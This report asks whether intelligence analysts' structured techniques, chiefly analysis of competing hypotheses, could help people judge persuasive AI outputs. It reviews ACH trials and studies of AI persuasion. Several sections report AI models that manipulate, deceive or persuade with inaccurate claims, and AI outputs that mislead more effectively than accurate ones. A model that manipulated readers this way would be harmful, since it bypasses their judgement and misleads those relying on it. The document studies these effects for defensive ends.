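# Structured Analytic Techniques as Defences Against Persuasive AI Outputs

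## What structured analytic techniques are and what persuasive AI outputs demand of them

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's hypotheses, evidence and assumptions explicit so that anyone can check them. Intelligence services teach them as a guard against the analyst's own habits of thought and against adversaries who plant false evidence. People who use AI systems now face a similar problem, because a chatbot can produce a fluent case for almost any conclusion, true or false, and the evaluator (the person who must decide whether to accept an AI output) often has little else to go on. Whether these techniques would help the evaluator is an empirical question.

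### How intelligence services came to use them

Intelligence analysts read what the rest of their service collects, such as agents' reports, intercepted messages and satellite images, and write judgements for policymakers. They might judge whether a government will retaliate for a bombing or whether a defector is genuine. The evidence is usually incomplete, and some of it may have been planted to deceive them. According to the US National Academies, experts outperform novices when a task has well-structured cues but do no better when the cues are ambiguous, as they often are in intelligence.

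The techniques owe most to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who moved from operations to analysis in 1975. He became interested in how analysts know what they think they know through the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector whom the CIA first took for part of a Soviet plot and later accepted as genuine. Heuer had believed in the plot himself for a time. In 1984 he developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), now the best known of the techniques, for a government course on Soviet deception. ACH was thus designed with deception in mind, which is one reason to take seriously the idea of applying it to AI.

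Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book for the CIA, sets out the psychology behind the method. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the usual approach "satisficing". The analyst picks the answer that seems most likely, looks for evidence that fits it, and stops after finding plenty. But most of this evidence would also fit the rival answers.

For years, structured analytic techniques were optional for analysts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) traces the change to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed mistaken judgements about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Inquiries into the attacks focused mostly on relations between the CIA and the FBI, but the research organisation RAND, which interviewed analysts across the US agencies, argued that analysis was also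 central to the failure.

The U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* required the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their own conclusions where appropriate. It also required regular reviews of finished reports to check, among other things, whether the writers had kept intelligence separate from their own assumptions. The Act's sections on analysis do not mention structured techniques, although Mandel and colleagues write that it mandated them. The explicit instruction for analysts to use them routinely came in a 2007 directive from the Director's office.

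Testing of the techniques lagged well behind their use. Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014 for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* and found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected its work. In their own small review of finished reports, those that used the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes. Broader coverage is welcome, but it does not show that the reports were right more often. Heuer doubted the need for experiments. In an August 2010 email to an association of intelligence teachers, he asked whether common sense was not enough to show that weighing inconsistent evidence improves analysis.

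### What the techniques ask of an analyst

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) presents twelve techniques, and a later manual by Heuer and a colleague has more than fifty. Those relevant to persuasion fall into roughly four groups.

Hypothesis matrices, such as the prototypical Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), have the analyst rate how consistent each item of evidence is with every hypothesis, then prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. They are mainly meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, favour or overweight evidence for what one already believes.

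Assigned critics address group behaviour rather than the evidence. In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the favoured conclusion, whatever they believe. This is meant to counter groupthink, the pull towards agreement that discourages members of a group from voicing doubts. Authentic dissent, by contrast, comes from someone who holds the opposing view.

Some techniques audit assumptions and sources. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and question it, which may expose, for example, an unspoken belief that foreign leaders reason as their own leaders do. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) adds the rule that analysts should judge the source and the information separately, because an excellent source can pass on a third-hand rumour and a poor one is occasionally right. This rule seems useful well beyond intelligence.

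Deception checklists put the analyst in the adversary's place. In Heuer's chapter, analysts ask what motive, opportunity and means a foreign planner would have for deceiving them, and what the planner could gain or lose by it. It is a mistake to dismiss deception because there is no sign of it. Heuer argues that if the planner is competent, analysts should not expect to find signs readily.

The chief biases that Artner and colleagues list do not include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests how strong this bias can be. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an AI adviser. Without feedback on whether their final answers were correct, participants were persuaded 48% of the time by advisers with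 a consistently wrong record, compared with 38% for advisers with a consistently right one. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

Confirmation bias and automation bias can have opposite effects on an evaluator's judgment. When an evaluator starts with the correct answer and an AI argues for a wrong one, confirmation bias gives the evaluator some protection. A technique that teaches people to consider rival hypotheses more fairly removes part of that protection. This is only an inference from how the techniques work, but it means that a technique's success against confirmation bias cannot simply count as success against persuasive AI.

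### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Probability theory supplies a standard for how far a piece of evidence ought to move someone. The base rate is how probable a hypothesis is before one considers the evidence at hand. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule joins them, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

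posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Mandel and colleagues wrote a fictional case in which a detainee belongs to one of four tribes, two hostile and two friendly. The hostile tribes make up 35% of the population, so the prior odds that the detainee is hostile are 35 to 65, or about 0.54. The detainee speaks Zimban, as do 75% of people in each hostile tribe and 25% in each friendly one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, the posterior odds are about 1.62, and the probability of hostility is 62%. Someone who forgot the base rate and treated the two sides as equally common would have put it at 75%.

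Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from one, so that it helps distinguish between the hypotheses. Diagnosticity depends on which hypotheses the analyst is comparing. In the same case, 90% of the hostile Conda tribe and 90% of the friendly Dengo are under 40, so learning that the detainee is under 40 doesn't help decide between those two. But only 10% of the friendly Bango are under 40, so the same fact favours Conda over Bango by nine to one.

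### Error, advocacy and deception

An evaluator may be facing an honest mistake, a one-sided argument or a deliberate attempt to mislead, and the right likelihood ratio is different for each.

An AI makes an honest error when it is wrong without anyone having set it to favour either answer. In that case, the weight its answer deserves depends on its reliability. If a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, then a "yes" from it has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The evaluator has to find out how often the system is right and notice the kinds of question on which that rate does not hold.

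In one-sided advocacy, somebody, such as a campaign or a seller, instructs the system to argue for a position. Its claims may all be true, but it would have argued for the position whether or not it was correct, so the fact that it does so has a likelihood ratio of one. The evaluator has to judge the individual claims and imagine what an equally able advocate would have said for the other side. Hypothesis matrices and assigned critics look well suited to this on paper.

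Deliberate deception is harder because the deceiver can shape the evidence. Suppose the only report that the detainee speaks Zimban comes from an interpreter who wants the detainee locked up and would have made that report 75% of the time whether or not the detainee was hostile. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1, so the odds stay at 35 to 65. An analyst who works through the evidence diligently but takes the report at face value will still arrive at 62%. As a partial answer, Heuer's chapter suggests marking each item in the matrix by how easily someone could have faked it. But the mark is only as reliable as the analyst's guess, and evaluators of AI text may have little to base a guess on.

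*LLM Wardens* (2026) draws a related distinction, taken from El-Sayed and colleagues, between rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and sound argument, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts and exploits cognitive biases. Deception is manipulation in which the model tries to instil a false belief. In these terms, a persuasive output is any AI text that shifts a reader's belief or choice, whether or not the text is true. It is manipulative if it does so by misleading the reader or bypassing their judgement.

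An evaluator cannot safely infer from the operator's intentions which of these they are reading. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that manipulation often emerges even under seemingly benign prompts. Evaluators also cannot count on false text being less convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones did.

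### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and skilled humans at persuasion. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for that stance, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

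The human side included 56 elite debaters, all semifinalists or better at a big international tournament. They voted on which stances to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, they moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points. Winners of an online persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the online workers by 8.2. Many of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

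In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a control conversation did, and AI raised 21.3 pence more.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human message length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across the different groups of persuaders, the number of such claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage lies in the volume of information. But by the paper's figures, the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation and did as well as the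 slowed AI, so something besides the number of claims must have helped them.

The results on accuracy are more troubling for anyone hoping to defend evaluators. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants were not doing the checking that structured techniques are supposed to prompt. The volume of claims that seems to make AI persuasive also makes its output slow to check. Testing 37 claims from a fifteen-minute conversation against only two hypotheses means filling in a matrix of 74 cells.

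*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with ordinary campaign material in two survey experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models from 2025. A conversation with an AI raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The two are not fully comparable, because the chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical exchange and the video lasted a minute at most. Telling the models to persuade with facts made no clear difference overall, and it made GPT-4.1 noticeably less persuasive.

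These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The small remaining effect may matter a good deal if people talk to AI every day, but the immediate effect is more relevant to an evaluator who has to approve code or a medical recommendation the same day.

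### How to tell whether a defence works

Most of this research measures belief change, which is how far people's views move between surveys taken before and after the conversation. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that such surveys capture only short-term shifts and miss how people interpret the machine they are talking to. A more basic problem for this report is that questions about topics such as immigration policy have no agreed correct answer, so belief change cannot show whether a person ended up better or worse off. The measure adds movement towards a correct AI to movement towards an incorrect one, though only the first is an improvement.

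Tasks with known answers allow better measurement, because researchers can record how often evaluators decide correctly when the AI is right, when it is wrong, and overall. They can also measure discernment, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, as opposed to trusting all outputs less. A crude measure of discernment is the share of correct outputs that people accept minus the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The invented figures below show how easily a single measure can mislead.

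| Evaluator | Accepts right outputs | Rejects wrong outputs | Discernment (gap in acceptance) | Overall accuracy if 80% of outputs are right | Overall accuracy if 20% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 90% | 30% | 20 points | 78% | 42% |
| Trusts everything less | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 66% | 54% |
| Tells right from wrong better | 90% | 70% | 60 points | 86% | 74% |

An experiment that used only wrong AI outputs would show a large improvement for the evaluator in the second row, from 30% to 50%, even though that evaluator has learned nothing about which outputs to doubt. A warning that AI makes mistakes might well have this effect. Overall accuracy is no more reliable on its own, because it depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs. General distrust lowers it by 12 points when the AI is mostly right and raises it by 12 when the AI is mostly wrong. A trial therefore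 needs to include both kinds of output and report the results for each separately.

Mandel and colleagues point out that virtually all published studies of ACH before theirs lacked a quantitative measure of accuracy and instead examined outcomes such as whether the method reduced confirmation bias. A technique could reduce confirmation bias and still leave people wrong just as often.

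## Analysis of competing hypotheses and its trial with fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues supplied the missing measure of accuracy by giving fifty UK intelligence analysts a puzzle with a calculable answer and having half of them solve it with ACH. The ACH users were no more accurate than the others, and on several measures they did slightly worse. How much this counts against the method depends partly on how the analysts used it. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reconstructed this from the pages that the same fifty analysts filled in.

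### The eight steps

Heuer set out the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, and the trial used a later version of it. An analyst following the trial's worksheet goes through these steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two can be true together.
2. List the evidence that bears on them, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true but does not see.
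3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Taking one row at a time, mark each cell as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable, and double the mark if the evidence is particularly compelling.
4. Delete the rows that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and consider whether to merge hypotheses or add new ones.
5. Add up the inconsistent marks in each column. The hypothesis with the lowest total is tentatively the most likely.
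6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong, misleading or open to another interpretation.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and explain why the others lost.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

Heuer calls the third step perhaps the most important and the one analysts are most likely to misunderstand. Analysts take one piece of evidence at a time and compare it with every hypothesis, instead of going through all the evidence for one favoured hypothesis. This should show them how much of the evidence fits every hypothesis. In Heuer's example, on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Saddam Hussein's public statement gets the same mark for every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more useful evidence, because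 they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

### How the ratings become a ranking

In the usual numerical version, the analyst rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues illustrate this with five items of evidence and two hypotheses. The first hypothesis has four ratings of +2 and one of −2, and the second has three zeros, a +1 and a −1. The second ranks higher because its negative ratings total −1 rather than −2, although only one of the five items is consistent with it.

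Heuer argued for ignoring the pluses because it is easy to make a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, while hard evidence against one is difficult to find and means a lot when it turns up. He also didn't want analysts to follow the totals blindly. He called the ranking rough and advised analysts who disagreed with the matrix to work out which factor they had left out and add it.

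Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the ideas of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientific hypotheses can be refuted but never proved. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. Intelligence hypotheses are usually about a particular case, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. A single report against such a hypothesis rarely rules it out, but makes it somewhat less probable. How much less depends on how well the rival hypotheses explain the report.

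The instructions also leave "consistent" undefined. One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence would be likely if the hypothesis were true, another that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, and another just that the two seem to go together. Even analysts who agree about the evidence can rank the hypotheses differently. Suppose that five items count weakly against hypothesis A, for a total of −5, and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. An analyst who uses −2 freely gives B −6 and prefers A. An analyst who seldom uses −2 gives B −3 and prefers B. (The example is from Mandel and colleagues, whose text has the two preferences the wrong way round.)

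### The tribe task

The puzzle was the case of the detainee who speaks Zimban, now with all the evidence. Two tribes are hostile, the Acanda (5% of the population) and the Conda (30%), and two are friendly, the Bango (20%) and the Dengo (45%). The analysts learned twelve facts about the detainee and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The table gives the probability of each fact for a member of each tribe. Where the detainee lacks a characteristic, the figure is the share of the tribe that lacks it.

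| Fact about the detainee | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is under 40 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses social media | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Speaks Zebin | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Has a job | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Does not practise a religion | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Is not from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Was not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
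| Does not have high socio-economic status | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Has no political affiliation | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Does not have fair skin | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the probability that a random member matches the detainee on all twelve is the product of the figures in that tribe's column. For the Conda, this is about 8.5 in a million. Bayes' rule multiplies each product by the tribe's base rate and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Independence is a simplification, since younger people in a real population would probably use social media more, but the researchers found no sign that the analysts had considered such links.

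| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Matches on all twelve facts, per million members | 9.3 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Probability by Bayes' rule | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Probability if all tribes were equally common | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| ACH inconsistency score | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

The last two rows are this text's own calculations from the published percentages, and so are the further sums below. Neither paper reports them.

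The detainee fits the Acanda slightly better than the Conda, so the Acanda would be the best answer if the tribes were equally common. But there are six times as many Conda as Acanda, and accounting for the base rates moves the Acanda from first place to last. An ACH matrix omits this information unless an analyst thinks to add it as a row.

The inconsistency scores come from rating a probability of 10% as −2, a probability of 25% as −1 and everything else as 0. Some of those zeros might deserve a +1 or +2, but this would not change the scores, because only negative ratings count. Each column has two cells of 10% and three of 25%, so every tribe scores −7, although by Bayes' rule the Conda are more than five times as probable as the Acanda.

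Some of the lost information is in the cells that score zero, where 40% and 90% count the same. The rows for clothing and skin consist entirely of such cells, so an analyst using these ratings would delete them at step 4 as useless. Yet only these two rows distinguish the Conda from the Dengo. The other ten facts fit both tribes equally well, while clothing and skin together favour the Conda by 2.25 to 1, just enough to outweigh the larger number of Dengo. Without those two rows, even a perfect application of Bayes' rule would pick the wrong tribe, with the Dengo at 49% and the Conda at 32%. Moving the cut-off so that 40% also scores −1 does not fix the count, because the Dengo, the second most probable tribe, then fall to last place at −9.

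A method that counts only the evidence against each hypothesis can still reproduce Bayes' rule exactly, if each penalty is the number of times one must halve 100% to reach the probability in the cell. A probability of 50% then gives a penalty of 1, 25% gives 2, 10% gives about 3.3 and 90% gives only about 0.15. With the base rates converted to penalties in the same way, the totals are 18.6 for the Conda, 19.2 for the Dengo, 20.2 for the Bango and 21.0 for the Acanda, which is the correct order. ACH goes wrong on this task because it rounds the smaller penalties down to zero and adds no penalty for a tribe being rare. Heuer's chapter suggests an optional refinement in which analysts write a probability in each cell instead of a plus or minus, but it gives no rule for combining the probabilities.

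### How the two groups did

The researchers randomly assigned 25 analysts to each group. The ACH group had a half-day of training in the method and then worked through its eight steps on paper. The control group was trained after the experiment and could use any approach, but its instructions told members to consider how likely all the hypotheses were, name the most diagnostic information and say why they rejected the alternatives. These instructions match the seventh step of the ACH worksheet almost word for word. The trial therefore compared the full procedure with a short prompt to consider every hypothesis, which is a tougher test for ACH than a comparison with no guidance.

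Everyone then gave a probability for each tribe. The main measure of accuracy was the mean absolute error, the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the Bayesian ones. It was 0.26 in the ACH group and 0.21 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 0.02 advantage for ACH to a 0.11 disadvantage. Mandel and colleagues also reported a 62% chance that a randomly chosen analyst from the ACH group would be less accurate than one from the control group.

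Neither group did well. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would have had an error of 0.33, so the analysts had learned something from the evidence. But ignoring the evidence and writing 25% for every tribe would have given an error of about 0.13, lower than the average in either group. Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of 25 analysts in the ACH group and 8 of 24 in the control group correctly rated the Conda as the most likely tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

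Much of the error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. The four tribes covered every possibility, yet the average total was 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, in which people give the parts of something more total probability when they judge each part separately than they give the whole. The same analysts' probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" added up to about 100%, so they understood the principle when there were only two options. The difference in totals between the groups could be chance (p = 0.13), but inflated probabilities made up 73% of the error in the ACH group and 50% in the control group, and that difference was significant. After the researchers corrected the totals, the gap in accuracy between the groups almost vanished. ACH users ranked the tribes no worse than the control group did.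 If the method did harm here, it was mainly by encouraging analysts to overestimate the probability of all the hypotheses.

ACH clearly helped with one thing, judging how useful each piece of evidence was. The analysts rated the usefulness of each of the twelve cues, and the researchers compared these ratings with each cue's "probability gain", which is how much it improves the chance of naming the right tribe. Without any cues, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Knowing whether somebody is under 40 raises this to 58.5%, a gain of 13.5 percentage points. The average correlation between the ratings and the gains was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group, a very large difference. Rating evidence row by row seems to have the benefit Heuer hoped for.

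Yet this skill did not make the ACH group more accurate. Control analysts who tracked the value of the cues better had smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but there was almost no relation among ACH users (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues had not expected this and want to see it replicated. They tentatively suggest that ACH focuses analysts on the rows of the matrix, then gives them only a crude sum for combining each column.

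Part of the explanation may also be that probability gain measures each cue on its own. Zimban is one of the more useful cues by this measure, with a gain of about 11 points, and so is political affiliation. But this detainee speaks Zimban and has no political affiliation, and the two facts cancel out exactly. Clothing and skin colour each have a gain of zero, although together they decide between the Conda and the Dengo. An analyst could therefore rate every cue perfectly and still choose the wrong tribe. Similarly, someone reading a persuasive AI output has to weigh its claims together as well as pick out the strongest ones.

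### What the analysts did with the method

Dhami and colleagues coded what each analyst wrote down. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took any account of the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 control analysts. This is probably the most worrying result of the trial, because the base rates were printed in the task and were needed for the right answer. A worksheet with set boxes may lead people to overlook information that has no box. The ACH group still gave no fewer correct answers than the control group, perhaps because most of the control analysts who noticed the base rates did not know how to combine them with the other information.

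Most of the ACH group did not follow the rule about inconsistent evidence. Only five added up the inconsistent ratings alone, as they had just been taught. Nineteen counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence, and one counted only the consistent evidence. The seven-all tie calculated above comes from applying ACH as taught, so it cannot explain most of the group's results. Official guidance varies too. A British defence intelligence manual describes as ACH a different method, in which analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores. A defender could fairly say that the trial tested ACH as British analysts use it after half a day's training, and that strict users might do better, but the calculations give little reason to expect this on tasks like this one.

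The written record also shows that the procedure leaves much room for inconsistency. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the consistency ratings in the same way across all the evidence, compared with four of the nine control analysts whose scoring rule the researchers could check. Twenty ACH users had ties between tribes, as did 3 of the 16 control analysts who ranked all four. Nine ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. Heuer allowed analysts to overrule the matrix, but he expected them to add the missing factor to it so that others could see the reason. In those nine cases, the matrix would have misled an evaluator's manager who used it as an audit trail.

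The control group showed little confirmation bias for ACH to correct. Every control analyst considered all four tribes, 16 drew a matrix without having learned to, and only four relied solely on consistent evidence. The ACH group was more thorough in some respects. Twenty-three identified all twelve pieces of evidence, compared with 17 in the control group, and 15 checked how sensitive their conclusion was to a change in assumptions, compared with one. But when the ACH analysts listed future events to watch for, they were no more likely to name events that would count against their conclusion (19) than events that would support it (22).

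### Correcting and averaging the answers

The largest improvement in the trial came from processing the analysts' answers after they had finished. Mandel and colleagues first made each person's probabilities coherent, which here means that they add up to 100%. Their method finds the coherent set closest to the original. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the method subtracts 5 points from each to give 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This alone cut the mean error across all fifty analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each probability by the total instead did slightly better, at 0.13.

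The researchers then averaged the corrected probabilities of all fifty analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below its starting value. Averaging the probabilities of as few as three analysts gave most of the benefit. Giving extra weight to analysts with more coherent answers did no better than a plain average.

The 61% figure overstates the group's wisdom. When the researchers put random numbers through the same procedure, the error fell by a comparable amount. Averaging pulls any set of scattered guesses towards 25% for each tribe, which is already a fairly good answer on this task. Answering 25% for every tribe would have removed about two fifths of the analysts' original error. The order of the tribes is better evidence that the analysts had some real knowledge to pool. The larger the group, the closer its average came to the correct ranking, and random numbers showed no such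 improvement.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found similar results in a follow-up study, *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, which compared ACH with a procedure that breaks Bayes' rule into smaller parts. Neither method made people more accurate, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Correction and averaging again brought large gains.

These corrections take little effort, and a team that checks AI outputs could start using them immediately. Three colleagues could each write down how probable they think it is that a system's diagnosis is right before discussing it, then average their numbers. But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If the same persuasive explanation has misled all three in the same direction, their average will be wrong in that direction too. Making the numbers coherent does not fix this either, since probabilities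 can add up to 100% and still favour the wrong answer.

### How far the result reaches

With only 25 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and the observed gap in accuracy was about half that. Both groups also performed poorly, which made a difference even harder to detect. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from ACH on this kind of task, but only weak evidence that ACH does harm. It still undermines the view, which two of the researchers say they have often met among intelligence professionals, that there is nothing to lose by training people in such techniques.

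The analysts were also inexperienced. Their average age was 28, and they had been in the job for an average of 14 months, with a wide spread that suggests a few veterans raised the average. People who have used ACH for years may apply it more consistently. But half a day of training for fairly new staff is probably as much as most organisations would give the people who check their AI systems, so the sample is reasonable for this report.

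The task is a more serious limitation. It gave the analysts exact percentages and all of the hypotheses and evidence. Mandel and colleagues accept that real intelligence problems are murkier, but they see no reason why ACH should help with those if it cannot help with a neat one. This argument is strong for rating and adding up the evidence, which should be easiest when the numbers are given. It is weaker for the rest of the procedure. The analysts did not have to think of hypotheses missing from the list, something Heuer thought people were rather bad at, and none of them started out favouring one tribe. ACH is meant to loosen people's attachment to a theory, so it has little to offer those who have not formed one. The trial therefore does not show how ACH would affect an evaluator who has just read an AI's confident case for a single answer.

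The trial deliberately excluded deception. The analysts read that the detainee had taken a truth serum, that the information was accurate, and that this made the task easier than in real life. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2023) later dropped the assumption that the evidence was perfectly accurate, but unreliable evidence is not the same as evidence deliberately arranged to mislead.

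The version of ACH that the analysts learned accounts for doubtful sources by letting them rate an item's credibility as low, medium or high. In the scoring that Dhami and colleagues describe, an inconsistent item normally counts for 1 point and a highly inconsistent one for 2, but low credibility reduces these to 0.7 and 1.4. The least credible evidence therefore keeps 70% of its weight, even though an advocate's unsupported claim should have none because its likelihood ratio is one. An evaluator who rated all of a one-sided chatbot's unsupported claims as "low credibility" would still let them largely determine the result.

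## Other experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses

The trial with fifty analysts did not settle whether ACH weakens a belief that someone already holds, and several other experiments tested this. Dhami and colleagues criticise this older research as vague about which features of ACH it tests, but its participants did have an opinion to defend before they used the method.

### The explosion on the USS Iowa

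Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an early comparison of ACH with less formal approaches in January 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes the results as a significant advantage for ACH. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) calls them mixed, because ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

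Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which a journal republished in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. They asked 24 employees of a large research company why a gun turret had exploded on the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. Nobody has ever established the cause. The participants considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too fast or too far, friction had built up static electricity, or the gun captain had hidden an incendiary device between the bags. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations. Half first took a tutorial in ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. The other half just read the evidence, then filled in the same matrix at the end.

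The researchers arranged the evidence so that the first two rounds favoured the crewman and the gun captain, while the later rounds brought more evidence against both. The researchers rated friction the best explanation by the end, but neither group came to agree. ACH users raised friction from 23 points to 32 and the others lowered it slightly, from 30 to 28.5, but individuals varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

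Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias by correlating each person's confidence in an explanation after one round with how favourably that person rated the next round's evidence about it. In an unbiased reader, the two should be roughly unrelated. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, which is no real difference. However, the results differed by experience. Among the twelve participants who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among the twelve who had, with a median of 9.5 years in the job, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that chance could explain.

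This is probably the most encouraging result for ACH in the literature, and most people who evaluate AI outputs are more like the novices than the analysts. But the result is very fragile. Seven novices used ACH and five did not, so one or two unusual people could have produced the 0.77. The researchers had not planned the comparison and call it fortuitous that the sample included so many analysts. Their significance test (p < 0.001) also treats 108 observations from twelve people as independent, which makes the result look firmer than it is.

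A more dependable finding is that participants almost always agreed on which way a piece of evidence pointed, but gave it more weight if it supported the hypothesis they favoured. They might mark it +2, for example, where someone else would have put +1. ACH leaves this weighting to the user, so a person who conscientiously works through every cell of the matrix can still fill it with biased numbers.

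Software does not seem to change this much. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes tests of an ACH program and a group version, both developed at the Palo Alto Research Center, where Pirolli worked. People who used the program considered no more evidence or hypotheses than people who did ACH by hand. In the group version, teams whose members started with different biases showed less confirmation bias than teams whose members shared one, but they did no better than people working alone. Pirolli concludes that the tools can reduce confirmation bias, but the comparison between teams is better evidence for mixing people with different starting views than for the tools, and an organisation could do that without an ACH matrix.

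### An Iraqi weapons scenario and a criminal case

In a 2019 experiment that Karvetski and Mandel cite, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. The scenario came from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Whitesmith looked for confirmation bias and for serial position effects, in which information counts for more because it comes first or last. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed either. But the groups were small. By Whitesmith's figures, the study had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), so it could well have missed a modest benefit.

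The possibility that someone was being dishonest had the most influence on how credible participants found a piece of information. This was a sensible thing to consider, but the Cabinet Office's version made no use of it. Participants rated the credibility of each item without guidance on how to do so, and the ratings did not count towards the score.

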